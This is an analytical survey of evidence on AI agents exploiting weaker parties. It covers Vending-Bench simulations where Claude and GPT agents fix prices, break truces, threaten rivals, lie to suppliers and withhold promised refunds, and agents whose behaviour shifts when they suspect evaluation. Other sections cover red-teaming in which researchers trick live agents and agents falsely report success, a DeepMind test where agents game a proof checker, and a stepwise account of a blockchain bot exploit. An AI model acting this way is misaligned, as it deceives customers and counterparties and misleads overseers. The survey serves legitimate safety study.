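Whether the threat was coercive depends on what the competitor had given up. If it could return to its old suppliers on the old terms, being cut off would have left it no worse off than if the two had never traded. If it had let those relationships lapse, or no longer had the cash for a large order, the threat would have been much more serious. In either case, Mythos Preview had helped create the weakness it was using, unlike a seller that merely finds a rival out of stock.

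Andon Labs tested only early versions of this model because Anthropic couldn't give it access to the final one. Based on its own character tests, Anthropic expected the final model to do at least slightly better.

Claude Fable 5 planned something similar in June. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes reasoning in which the model planned to make a competitor rely on it for stock and to profit from that control. In another passage, the model noted that a rival was short of cash and aimed to get the largest possible margin from that rival. A plan in an agent's reasoning is weaker evidence than a completed deal, and this plan can't have earned much overall, because Fable 5 finished behind both of its rivals.

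Claude Opus 4.8, released shortly before Fable 5, threatened rivals differently. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it often warned members of a cartel that it would start a price war if they lowered their prices. It told one competitor that it and a partner had "far deeper reserves" and that the competitor would "bleed out first".

The competitor in this case had less cash, and the threat was a response to its lower prices. A price war would have been good for customers, so the threat used the competitor's weakness to extract money from them. Andon Labs says it found no deceptive or power-seeking behaviour in Opus 4.8 of the kind it had seen in other recent Claude models, and lists price-fixing as the only remaining misconduct. That seems a little generous, since telling a poorer rival to obey or be driven out of business is at least close to coercion.

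### Broken truces and fixed prices

On 24 July, Claude Opus 5 played against GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI and Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All three paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece, 2026, quoting the news site TechCrunch).

Customers in this market look for the lowest price, so undercutting rivals by one cent can win all the sales. Suppose customers buy 90 bottles a day. At $2.15, each machine sells 30 bottles and makes $19.50. A machine that charges $2.14 while the others stay at $2.15 could sell all 90 and make $57.60. If the others match its price the next day, each machine sells 30 bottles again and makes $19.20. The cheat has gained $38.10 once and now loses 30 cents a day, so it takes 127 days to lose what it gained. If the others instead cut their prices to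 $1.60 and the cheat has to follow, each machine makes only $3 a day, and the cheat's gain is gone within three days. Rivals can deter cheating this way only if they are willing to lose profit themselves.

Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all the July runs, Sol broke 2 and Kimi K3 broke 1. These totals don't account for how many truces each model made. If Opus 5 had made 40 and Sol only 3, Sol would have been the less reliable partner. The totals also don't show which agent each broken truce was with, so they can't establish whether Opus 5 singled out weaker agents. Kimi K3 might be considered the weakest, since it ended with about $3,200, less than half as much as either of the others, but Opus 5 may have mostly broken truces with Sol.

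Breaking a truce can also benefit customers, because a truce in this market is often an agreement to keep prices up. An agent that secretly lowers its price deceives its rivals while charging customers less. An agent that kept every such agreement would look better on this measure, but customers would pay more for drinks.

Anthropic's models differ in how readily they start cartels. In five Arena runs with Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed one. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals and GPT-5.5 never did, although it had joined cartels in an earlier round. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which could explain some of the difference. But after Andon Labs adjusted for the total number of emails, Fable 5's rate of emails about coordinating prices was still more than twice that of Opus 4.8.

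Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, whose agents nearly always ended their conflict over the Python program in a truce. In a market, agents this willing to reach agreements with competitors might form a cartel.

Some agents recognised that the agreements were wrong. Fable 5 described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run suggested that an agreement could pass as "market stabilization". Opus 5 noted that fixing prices might violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. It later proposed price floors and a division of products, so that the machines wouldn't compete on the same items.

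### Customers who want their money back

The customers are weaker than any of the agents. They can complain about a faulty product, but the agent that sold it decides whether to pay.

When a customer called Bonnie complained about an expired Snickers bar, Opus 4.6 promised her $3.50. In its reasoning, it then decided not to send the money, reconsidered because every action in the simulation takes time and answering more emails would use time worth more than $3.50, and finally decided again not to send it. At the end of the year, Opus 4.6 listed "refund avoidance" among its successful strategies and estimated that it had saved hundreds of dollars.

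This is clearer exploitation than the sale to GPT-5.2. Opus 4.6 lied to Bonnie about a payment it had agreed to make and counted on her to give up. The false promise could also be worse for her than an honest refusal, because a person waiting for a promised refund may complain later than one who was refused.

Models differ more in their treatment of customers than in almost anything else. In another round, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items. Opus 4.7 paid none, while GPT-5.5 paid them all. In the July round, Opus 5 paid $8.54 over six runs, while Sol paid $655.

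The $655 that Sol's honesty cost was about $109 a run, or 1.5% of its final balance of roughly $7,400. Sol still finished about $400 ahead of Opus 5. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring the emails would save money and tokens (the units of text that a model processes) because there was no clear penalty. This is Becker's reasoning with a probability of punishment close to zero. A Harvard study by Soltes also found agents that stopped considering refunds, and the weaker party was again the customer.

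Agents also lied to suppliers. Opus 4.6 told one supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, although it was also ordering elsewhere, and got a 40% discount. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Fable 5 all made up offers from other suppliers. Suppliers are in a weaker position because they can't see what their competitors have offered. But they can still refuse to lower their prices, and some suppliers in the simulation are swindlers, so not all of them are victims.

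### Whether misconduct won

If exploitation were a reliable way to make money here, the worst-behaved models should have finished first. They often didn't.

| Arena round | Result | Difference in conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 earned more | Opus 4.7 invented quotes and paid no refunds; GPT-5.5 quoted real prices and paid them all |
| Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 finished behind both | Opus 4.8 fixed prices but did not deceive others as Opus 4.7 had |
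| Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 finished behind both | Only Fable 5 proposed cartels |
| Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 | Sol about $7,400, Opus 5 about $7,000, Kimi K3 about $3,200 | Opus 5 broke the most truces and paid few refunds |

Several news reports named the wrong winner of the July competition. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) both put Opus 5 first with $11,182. TechFeed attributes that figure to the single-agent test, where Opus 5 set the record. The mistake makes lying to rivals look like the winning strategy. In the competition, Opus 5 lost to Sol, which also misbehaved but broke fewer truces and refunded its customers.

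Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 and earned less, which seems to support the opposite conclusion, but it also made many mistakes that had nothing to do with scruples. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It often left its machine mostly empty. It charged much more than its rivals for Coke and wrote about "premium positioning" when the sales stopped. It also rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times in each run.

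Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, and invented quotes could account for some of that difference. But inventing quotes wasn't essential to success in the Arena, since GPT-5.5 quoted real prices and beat Opus 4.7. Andon Labs also found that Opus 4.8 did much better in the single-agent test when it reasoned less. At the highest reasoning setting, it used about five times as many reasoning tokens, so it more often had to replace its record of earlier events with a summary. Losing track of those events is a more likely cause of its poor results than honesty.

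The rankings show that a model can come first without cheating its customers, which suggests that skill at running the business matters more to the final balance than cheating does. Exploitation may still raise profits. GPT-5.5 might have earned more by refusing refunds, and Opus 4.6 presumably made money on every marked-up chocolate bar.

### Instructions to do whatever it takes

The agents were arguably doing what they were told, since their instructions asked for profit by whatever means and threatened to shut down the losers. A threat of removal was also enough to make agents behave worse in the debates that Ma and colleagues ran. Anthropic says the wording was unusually direct in inviting an agent to pursue a single goal, but it is not certain how much this contributed to the agents' behavior. It advises developers to be more careful with such instructions for Opus 4.6 than for earlier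 models.

But the prompt can't explain why one model pays every refund and another pays none. GPT-5.5 was also competing for profit, and it treated that goal as compatible with honest dealing. The differences must come at least partly from the models themselves, probably from their training. The prompt may bring out a tendency that would stay hidden under gentler instructions. Andon Labs could test this by running the same model with and without the demand to do whatever it takes.

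People also disagree about what such an instruction permits. Lying in poker or in board games such as Diplomacy is not dishonest, because all the players have agreed to it. Some see a business simulation as the same sort of game, in which bluffing a supplier about a rival quote is normal. Others object that nobody in the simulation agreed to be deceived, and that real owners routinely give instructions to maximise profit. The second view seems stronger for refunds, because a shopkeeper told to do whatever it takes would not usually conclude that the owner wanted customers cheated out of $3.50.

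### Agents that know it is a simulation

The agents may also have realised that no real person would lose anything. Opus 4.6 referred to "in-game time" and called its world a simulation. Fable 5 decided it could reasonably skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway".

Andon Labs accepts that Fable 5 clearly knew its actions would hurt nobody in the real world, and writes that a model which believes this can use it to rationalise what it does. After the tests of Opus 4.6, the company said it wasn't particularly concerned by the behaviour itself. It was worried that developers are moving from training helpful assistants towards training models to achieve goals. According to the company, models learn to misbehave where training rewards it but avoid thinking of themselves as bad, so they look for excuses, and being in a simulation is a convenient one.

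An agent may recognize that it is being tested without saying so. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, examined an early version of Opus 4.6 for Anthropic. The model mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions. But when the testers showed it two conversations and asked which was the test, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 likewise reports significant awareness of being evaluated, which the model doesn't always express.

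Awareness of the simulation could bias the results in either direction, since a model might cheat more than it would in a real shop if it thinks its victims are imaginary, or less if it suspects an examiner is reading. Opus 4.8 seems to have done some of both. It accepted one cartel after asking itself whether it would "get reported for" this and deciding that the rules didn't forbid it. It turned down another as "risky and probably against the rules".

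Andon Labs concludes that when Opus 4.8 behaved well, it usually did so out of fear of consequences. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused to collude on the grounds that "ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains". If these were the real reasons, Opus 4.8 should behave worse once it learns that management never acts, while Sonnet 4.5 shouldn't change much. The evidence for this is limited because a model's written reasoning may not be what caused its choice.

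Fable 5 also refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. The company speculates that the model avoids offences that are easy to detect but commits ones that are harder to catch, such as tacit collusion and small deceptions. This would be an important finding about oversight. A simpler possible explanation is that the model learned from human writing that people condemn insurance fraud, which is plainly a crime, but not bluffing about competing offers, which people do every day. One could test these explanations by giving agents opportunities to tell a minor lie that is easy to detect and to commit a serious fraud that is hard to detect.

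Anthropic's assessments are much more favourable than Andon Labs' stories might suggest. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 in its behaviour, and better than models from other developers. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports "no new concerning alignment properties". These accounts don't strictly contradict each other, because most of Anthropic's tests concern how a model treats its user or responds to harmful requests, and an agent could be honest with its owner while cheating the owner's competitors. A developer also has an interest in a good result, just as a company that sells testing has an interest in a striking one.

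### Few runs and one level of oversight

A simulated year produces thousands of messages but only one independent result, because an early quarrel or a lucky choice of supplier can affect everything that follows. Andon Labs points out that Fable 5's record of starting every cartel rests on five such runs. The company therefore ran 24 more tests in other business simulations, in which Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 10% of the time, so the evidence is only suggestive.

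The opponents also change from round to round. Opus 4.6 met a rival that had run out of stock, and a later model might have looked more considerate only because its rivals kept their machines full. A fairer test would give every model the same rival and count how often the model lied or made threats. The rival would be in trouble in half of the runs, for instance with an empty machine and $200 in the bank, and fully stocked in the other half. The stories from the Arena are mostly about what agents did to rivals in trouble, and there is no comparable record of how the same agents treated rivals that were doing well.

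The rounds also don't compare different levels of oversight. In July, management ignored every report, so the results show how agents behave when nobody enforces the rules, but not whether enforcement would have changed their behaviour. The agents may not even have believed they were safe from punishment. The automatic reply suggested that management might act, and an agent could only learn that it wouldn't by reporting somebody or by misbehaving and waiting. If agents worked this out, misconduct should rise over the year. Andon Labs could easily check this by counting lies per simulated month in the records it already has.

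### Theft and votes

Emergence, a company that sells agent software, has simulated societies as well as businesses. Its Emergence World simulations, from May and September 2026, featured theft, intimidation and a vote to remove an agent. Theft is easier to judge than a high price because the victim never agreed to anything. But unless the thieves chose victims that could not defend themselves, the thefts don't show that stronger agents exploit weaker ones. A vote to remove an agent is more ambiguous, because it may be how a community without police punishes a thief or how a majority gets rid of an agent with no allies, and the tally can look the same in both cases.

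## What deployed systems show

Unlike agents in simulations, programs in stock markets, on blockchains and among online shops have competed for real money for years, and some have always been faster or better informed than others. Their behavior shows what happens when unequal programs meet millions of times and their owners keep whatever they win. Most of these programs are not language models and follow rules that people designed for one narrow job, so their behavior can't show whether a language model would choose to exploit a weaker party.

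### Races to an outdated price

Latency arbitrage means profiting from another trader's delay. Suppose a trading program offers to sell 1,000 shares at £10.00 each, and news then makes them worth £10.01. The program sends the exchange a message to cancel its offer, but a faster program sends one to accept it. If the acceptance arrives first, the slower program sells its shares for £10 less in total than they are worth.

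*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) used an exchange's message data to identify races between traders. These data include failed attempts to trade or cancel. Ordinary market records omit those attempts, so races can't be identified from them. The paper found about one race a minute in each share of the FTSE 100, the main index of large British companies. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and they made up about 20% of trading volume.

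An average race is worth only about half a tick (a tick is the smallest amount by which the price can move). But Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races act like a tax of about 0.5 basis points on trading, or £5 on a £100,000 trade. Across the world's stock markets, this adds up to around $5 billion a year.

The faster program does not deceive or threaten the slower one. The trade is still arguably exploitation, because the slower program has already sent a cancellation and would clearly refuse the sale. However, anyone who posts a price knows that a faster trader may act on it before they can cancel, and they can cover that risk by setting slightly worse prices for everybody.

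The losers are also rarely weak. Six firms account for over 80% of wins and losses, so most losers are fast firms that may win the next race. Ordinary investors never enter a race but bear much of the cost through slightly worse prices. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating these races, for instance by handling orders in batches, would lower trading costs of this kind by 17%. Defenders of high-speed trading reply that fast firms have also made trading cheaper in other ways, which the study was not designed to measure. On this evidence, latency arbitrage looks more like a small charge on everyone than exploitation of weak programs by strong ones.

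### Sandwich trades

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly. On Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, a trade order traditionally waits in a public queue, where any program can read it before it takes effect. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian et al., 2019) is an early account of bots that get their own transactions processed before other people's.

In a sandwich trade, a bot buys just before another trader's purchase and sells just after it. *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) gives an example from 10 May 2025, when a trader spent 0.83 ether, Ethereum's currency, on a token called RATO. The exchange set prices with a formula that raised the price after each purchase.

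| Order | Transaction | Price of 100 million RATO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bot buys 319.5 million RATO for 1.587 ether | 0.497 ether |
| 2 | The trader buys 157.4 million RATO for 0.830 ether | 0.527 ether |
| 3 | The bot sells 319.5 million RATO for 1.642 ether | 0.514 ether |

The bot made about 0.055 ether, or roughly $130 before fees. According to the paper, the trader would have received almost 10 million (about 6%) more RATO without the bot. This probably understates the loss, because it assumes the trader would have paid the bot's average price, but the trader's order was smaller and would have pushed the price up less.

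Sandwich trades are very common. In *No Place to Hide*, Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026) counted 1.79 million sandwiches by 195 bots on orders in Ethereum's public queue between July 2023 and June 2026. The total depends heavily on how researchers tell a sandwich bot from a busy trader. Heimbach and colleagues counted a bot only if sandwiches made up at least 25% of its trades. A 33% threshold would reduce the total to 0.76 million, mainly by excluding one bot with 985,000 sandwiches.

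Many traders now send their orders privately. The share of Ethereum trades that went through the public queue fell from 60% in mid-2023 to below 20% in mid-2026. Private orders suffered far fewer sandwich attacks, 30,607 in three years, but the losses were sometimes substantial. *Sandwiched and Silent* (2025) examined 2,932 attacks on private orders in November and December 2024. Victims lost about $409,000, and attackers gained about $294,000.

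Seven bots carried out all 30,607 of those attacks. They probably belong to a single owner, judging by their code and by who set them up. Heimbach and colleagues could not prove how this owner learned of the orders, but about 63% of the victims appeared in the data of at least one order-flow auction. These auctions forbid sandwich attacks but let bots see a private order and bid for the right to trade straight after it, which can earn money without making the user's price worse.

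An attacker might learn more by combining two auctions than either is designed to reveal. One publishes some details of each order under a scrambled identifier, and the other mixes real orders with decoys. An attacker can scramble the second auction's identifiers in the same way and look for matches. Matches show which orders are real and may fill in missing details. Of the victims the researchers traced to an auction, 28% appeared in both of these auctions. Another auction shows the whole order to approved bots, and 62% of the traced victims appeared there.

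The numbers are much larger on Solana, a blockchain that has no public queue and sends orders directly to the computers about to process them. Heimbach and colleagues found 28.0 million sandwiches there by 8,631 bots, which made a total profit of $345 million after fees. They found none on Arbitrum or Monad, although bots did attack other blockchains with similar protections. A low count may therefore mean only that nobody has tried very hard yet.

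Sandwich trades fit the definition of exploitation much better than latency arbitrage does. The bot creates the bad price itself, and only because it has seen the victim's order. The victim would surely refuse if it knew about the bot and could make the same trade without it.

An order usually sets the worst price the trader will accept, and a sandwiched trade stays within that limit, so one could argue that the trader consented. But the limit, like the toner buyer's $60, is what the trader will tolerate, not what the trader thinks is fair. CoinDesk's *How 2 Brothers Allegedly Cheated a Noxious-But-Accepted Ethereum Practice for $25M* (2024) reports that the Ethereum community had more or less accepted the wider practice of profiting from transaction order because it is so hard to eliminate. The defence of sandwiching is weaker for private orders, whose senders had tried to avoid being sandwiched,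 and weaker still if a bot got the order from an auction that forbids sandwiches.

### The brothers who baited the bots

In April 2023, the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno took about $25 million from several sandwich bots in 12 seconds. They ran validators, which are computers that take turns to add the next block of transactions to Ethereum. BTC-Echo's *Ethereum* describes how the scheme worked:

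1. The brothers placed eight bait orders just before their validator's turn. The bots responded with plans to buy the same tokens first and sell them afterwards.
2. An intermediary called a relay normally keeps the contents of a block secret until the validator signs a promise to publish it unchanged. The brothers deliberately signed an invalid version. The relay did not check it properly and released the contents anyway.
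3. The network rejected the invalid block, so the brothers could submit another. They kept the bots' purchases but replaced their own bait purchases with large sales.
4. The bots bought at inflated prices and ended up with nearly worthless tokens.

Ethereum automatically penalises a validator that signs two blocks in the same turn. The penalty was about 1 ether, then worth $1,800, according to Protos' *$25 million Ethereum MEV exploit puts 'Code Is Law' on trial*. Detection was certain, but the penalty was less than a ten-thousandth of the $25 million gain, so in Becker's terms it was too small to deter the exploit.

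American prosecutors charged the brothers with wire fraud and related offences in May 2024. The defence argued that Ethereum has no central authority and that the brothers had merely outsmarted "predatory" bots. The jury could not agree on a verdict in November 2025. Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both men on 16 November 2026, closing the case, according to UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in $25M Ethereum case* (2026).

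Clarke found that the prosecution had not proved a material false statement, which wire fraud requires. The bait orders contained no promise to anyone. The invalid signature was false, but it did not affect the relay's behavior because the relay never checked the relevant fields. According to BTC-Echo, Clarke also observed that no trader who places an order in the public queue would agree to be the victim of a sandwich attack. This is almost the same test as asking which terms an informed party would refuse.

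The brothers gained by making a promise they meant to break, which most people would call deception. The court had to decide the narrower question of whether the false part influenced the program that received it. If other courts reason the same way, the law might protect weaker agents least, because an agent that fails to check what it receives could have less protection against deception than one that checks carefully.

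But other courts may well decide differently. A trial judge's ruling does not bind them, and Clarke relied partly on Ethereum being a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". A case about a marketplace with written rules could have a different result. Protos' *Code is Law* adds that the ruling does not address whether the scheme was moral or broke laws that prosecutors had not used.

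The case also shows how quickly an agent can lose its advantage. The bots had better information than the traders they sandwiched, but the validator could see the bots' plans and controlled the order of transactions.

### Faster pricing software

Online retailers also compete on speed, but over hours rather than microseconds. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) studied how often online retailers change their prices. Some could change them within an hour, and the fastest also seemed to have software that responds automatically to rivals. In Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms?*, Brown and MacKay report that retailers with faster pricing had lower prices.

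Slower sellers may be charging more because of the faster ones, even if the faster sellers' own prices are lower. A slow seller has less reason to set a low price when it knows its rival will react to any price it sets.

Suppose two sellers have no costs, and each sells 84 units, minus 2 for every dollar of its own price, plus 1 for every dollar of its rival's. If they set prices at the same time, both charge $28 and earn $1,568. If one can respond immediately to the other's price, the slower seller does best by charging $30, and the faster one responds with $28.50. The slower seller then earns $1,575 and the faster one about $1,625.

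The fast seller has gained on its rival, but the slow seller is also slightly better off than when they were equals. Customers pay more at both shops. Brown and MacKay's model gives similar results. The faster firm has lower prices and higher profits than the slower one, and in their simulation, unequal technology raises prices at all the retailers. The data cover only prices, so the higher profits are a prediction of the model.

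The victims are therefore the customers, not the slow seller. They are harmed much as they would be by a cartel, even though the sellers need not have agreed on anything. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) likewise argues that both firms end up charging more than they would in a competitive market. Someone who saw only the prices might think the market was competitive, because the seller with the best software looks like the one competing hardest. MacKay and Brown warned in a letter to the UK's competition authority that such effects may be hard to detect without seeing which technology each firm uses.

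### Live agents and the people who tricked them

Language-model agents have a much shorter record outside the laboratory. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in conditions fairly close to ordinary use. Six agents, four running on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6, had their own virtual machines, email accounts and access to a chat server. Over two weeks, 20 researchers tried to make them fail. In nearly all the cases where somebody took advantage of an agent, that person was one of the researchers.

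| What the researcher did | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Claimed to be short of time | Handed over records of 124 emails, mostly unrelated to the researcher |
| Asked for a whole email instead of the social security number in it | Sent the email with the number, after refusing to give the number alone |
| Rejected every apology for a real breach of privacy | Deleted names from its memory and agreed to leave the server |
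| Used the owner's display name in a new private chat | Deleted its own memory and settings |
| Told two agents to keep replying to each other | Kept up the exchange for at least nine days |
| Sent a series of large attachments | Let them fill up its owner's email server without warning the owner |
| Added orders to a rulebook that the agent trusted | Tried to get other agents to shut down |
| Posed as the owner and reported an emergency | Emailed a false accusation to its contacts |

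Several of these cases are clearly exploitation, because the researcher used a lie that the agent could not easily check. The agent whose owner was impersonated had caught the same trick earlier, when the researcher changed names within one chat, but in a new chat it couldn't see its earlier suspicions. The emails, files and computing time at risk usually belonged to the agent's owner.

Only the rulebook case involved an agent acting against other agents. A researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server that the researcher could still edit. The researcher then added a holiday on which Ash was to manipulate other agents into shutting down, and Ash sent a manipulative email to another agent, Flux. Ash also shared the constitution with a third agent without being asked, which could have let the researcher influence that agent too. All three agents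 ran on Kimi K2.5, so this was not a strong model exploiting a weak one, and Ash acted more like the researcher's tool.

Agents also protected each other. When a researcher made the same request of two Opus agents, Doug refused and Mira complied. Doug later warned Mira that the requests looked like an attempt to probe their systems, and Mira said it would stop complying.

This does not rule out exploitation among live agents. These agents rarely acted on their own initiative, even when told to, and nobody had given them competing goals. Shapira and colleagues were also looking for examples of failure and did not estimate how often each kind occurs.

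### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents with over two million registered accounts, is an obvious place to look for agents that cheat one another. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes it as having no human users. But *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that people got past the site's check for agents, posted large amounts of spam, and planted instructions in posts to manipulate the agents that read them.

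Even when an agent writes a harmful post, the idea may have come from its owner. Owners write the files that set an agent's personality, beliefs and posting rules, and some give their agents much more freedom than others. To show that an agent decided on its own to cheat another, an investigator would need those files and a log of the owner's instructions as well as the post.

Verified scams between agents on Moltbook are hard to find, and some of the best-documented incidents were tests. In one test that Shapira and colleagues describe, a researcher asked an agent to announce a fake system update on the site. The announcement contained coded instructions for other agents to send their identifiers to an outside address and spread false news. The agent decoded the instructions and refused to post them.

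In an incident that nobody seems to have planned, an agent named Ash wrote on Moltbook about deleting a confidential email, and another agent put Ash on an "arrests" list for stealing a password. The accusation was wrong, because the person who had sent the password had asked for the deletion. The post has since disappeared, and it is not clear whether the other agent's owner was involved. At most, one agent damaged another's reputation, and there is no sign that anybody gained from it.

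### What goes unreported

Developers could fill some of these gaps, but they have published little that would help. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) found that developers generally gave plenty of information about what their agents could do but only limited information about safety and risk management. The next edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), covers 30 widely used agents and has separate categories for safety and for how agents interact with the systems around them. Both editions describe the agents but not the deals they make, so even a complete entry would not reveal whether an agent was overcharging weaker counterparts.

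None of the incidents described here is a verified case of a stronger language-model agent exploiting a weaker one in ordinary use. The trading bots exploited parties that were slower or knew less, but they were not language models, and public blockchain records don't usually show whether the victim was a person or a program. The live agents were mostly victims of people. OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That is evidence that agents under weak oversight have harmed outsiders, but not that they seek out weaker agents.

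This absence of cases is weak evidence that such exploitation is rare. Researchers can count sandwich trades because blockchains keep a public record of every transaction, but private negotiations between two companies' agents leave no public record. Even on a blockchain, some attackers probably try to hide. By mid-2026, attackers on Solana split up their own trades in about 6% of sandwiches, most likely to avoid detection.

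Victims often see no reason to complain. A trader who receives 6% fewer tokens still sees a completed purchase, and the typical sandwich attack on Solana earned the bot only about $3. In Project Deal, people with the weaker model mostly did not notice that they had done worse. Owners may also get false reports from their own agents. In *Agents of Chaos*, agents sometimes reported success when they had failed. One agent, Ash, said it had deleted a confidential email that its owner could still see in the mailbox.

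Weaker agents can be cheated more often than equals but complain less, if they notice less of the cheating. Suppose stronger agents cheat in 200 of 1,000 deals with weaker agents and in 100 of 1,000 deals with equals. If the weaker agents notice 10% of the cheating, the equals notice 30%, and both report all the cheating they notice, there will be 20 complaints from weaker agents and 30 from equals.

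## Monitoring and sanctions

A complaint deters cheating only if somebody acts on it. Under Becker's condition, a market that detects every breach but punishes none won't deter an agent that cares only about profit. In September 2026, Google DeepMind published an experiment that came close to this case.

### Reports without penalties

*Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes how DeepMind gave 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71 mathematical problems to prove. The agents could post on a public board, send private messages, read every accepted proof in a shared library and report faults through a feedback channel. Their instructions required genuine proofs. An automatic checker judged each proof, and once it accepted one, the problem was closed to all other agents.

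The checker did not fully test whether a proof established the intended statement. One agent discovered this and got worthless proofs past the checker. The method spread in about 27 minutes as other agents copied it from the library or learned it through private messages. The agents had solved 37 problems honestly before the discovery, and they claimed the other 34 by cheating.

About 9 of the 100 agents cheated, and 5 more joined them after first following the rules. About 24 reported the cheating and 62 never noticed it. So nearly two-thirds of the agents that knew about the flaw reported it, although nobody had told them to. One tested the flaw, warned the others on the public board and filed a report. Some suggested better checks, or proposed revoking cheats' credit and reopening the affected problems.

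None of this stopped the cheating, because the agents couldn't remove a false proof, reopen a problem or block another agent, and nobody read the feedback as it came in. Two of the agents that complained also stopped competing, one until somebody repaired the checker and one for good, which left more of the fixed number of problems to the agents that cheated.

Some agents that began honestly saw the checker accept false proofs, and came to treat whatever it accepted as allowed, despite their instructions. Leaving a breach unpunished can therefore do more harm than the breach itself, because other agents learn what they can get away with.

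These counts describe one episode among copies of one model that could read each other's messages, so they are not 100 independent observations. If the agent that found the flaw had reported it instead, there might have been no cheating. The experiment also had no version in which a report led to a penalty, so it shows that agents can detect cheating by their peers, but not that punishment would have prevented it. The honest agents lost problems because they followed a rule that nobody enforced, not because they were less capable.

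According to The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?*, DeepMind recommends rules that the agents choose collectively and sanctions that start small and grow with repeated breaches. It advises against taking away agents' means of communication, arguing that they would then build hidden ones. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 set up their own message boards. In DeepMind's experiment, the same channels carried both the cheating method and the warnings. Every agent had these channels, so we can't tell whether the cheating would have spread more slowly without them.

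### Believing that somebody is watching

Monitoring can change behaviour even without a penalty. In Zeng and Rudzicz's tests of secret tools, some models became more scrupulous when told that an evaluator could inspect the decision, even though the prompt mentioned no punishment.

It is harder to say what an agent does when nobody is watching. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) points out that a person who is told they are unobserved still has beliefs about observation. The statement could be false, or the researcher could be testing how they behave when they wrongly believe they are unobserved. A person who doubts the statement might become more candid or more guarded. The paper's design avoids the problem by never mentioning an observer to the model.

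Zeng and Rudzicz's results suggest that language models have a similar problem. Observation reduced Opus 5's acceptance of the unfair private channel by 80 percentage points compared with a prompt that didn't mention an evaluator, but by only 44 points compared with a prompt stating that the evaluator could not inspect the decision. Both figures are imprecise, but a researcher who ran only the two conditions that mention an evaluator would have missed much of the reduction.

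*AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) separates the effect of being evaluated from the effect of having an audience. One group of agents is told that university researchers are recording and evaluating them, and a second gets the same warning with no mention of the university. A third is told that it is in a closed environment that nobody observes. A fourth is told that its intended audience is university researchers, but that nobody monitors or evaluates the session. If the fourth group behaved like the monitored groups, this would suggest that agents adjust to their audience rather than to the risk of a bad evaluation. The wording may reveal the experiment's purpose, since a prompt saying that responses are "absolutely NOT being observed" draws attention to observation.

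Such doubts make it hard to apply laboratory results to a real market. Suppose an agent lies in 5% of deals when it believes it is being observed and in 30% when it doesn't. If it believes it is being observed in 80% of laboratory deals, it lies in 10% of them. If it believes this in only 20% of market deals, it lies in 25% of them. More laboratory trials would make the 10% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the market rate. Laboratory results can also overstate cheating, if an agent cheats in a simulation because it thinks its victims are imaginary.

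One solution is for an inspector to pick real deals at random and check what the agents said against the records. The inspector would see how the agents behave in real deals without having to tell them anything, but would need access to both sides' records.

Deterrence also depends on how likely an agent thinks it is to be caught, which may differ from the true chance. Secret monitoring deters no agents until the first penalty. A false claim of monitoring may deter agents for a while, but those that test it and find that nothing happens will have less reason to believe the next claim.

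### A written ban and an enforced penalty

Many companies would first respond to an agent's bad behaviour by forbidding it in the prompt. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared such a ban with rules that carried penalties. Two firms, each run by an agent, repeatedly decided how much of two products to make. A product's price fell as the firms made more of it, and each firm could make one of the products more cheaply than its rival. The firms would each make both products if they competed, but they could collude by dividing the market so that each product had only one seller.

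The market comes from a 2024 study. The price was 100 minus half of the total quantity, and a firm's unit cost was 40 for one product and 50 for the other. Under ordinary competition, the price in theory is about 63 and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If the two firms divide the market, the price is 70 and each earns 1,800. Each firm therefore earns about 356 more a round by colluding, and customers pay nearly 7 more per unit.

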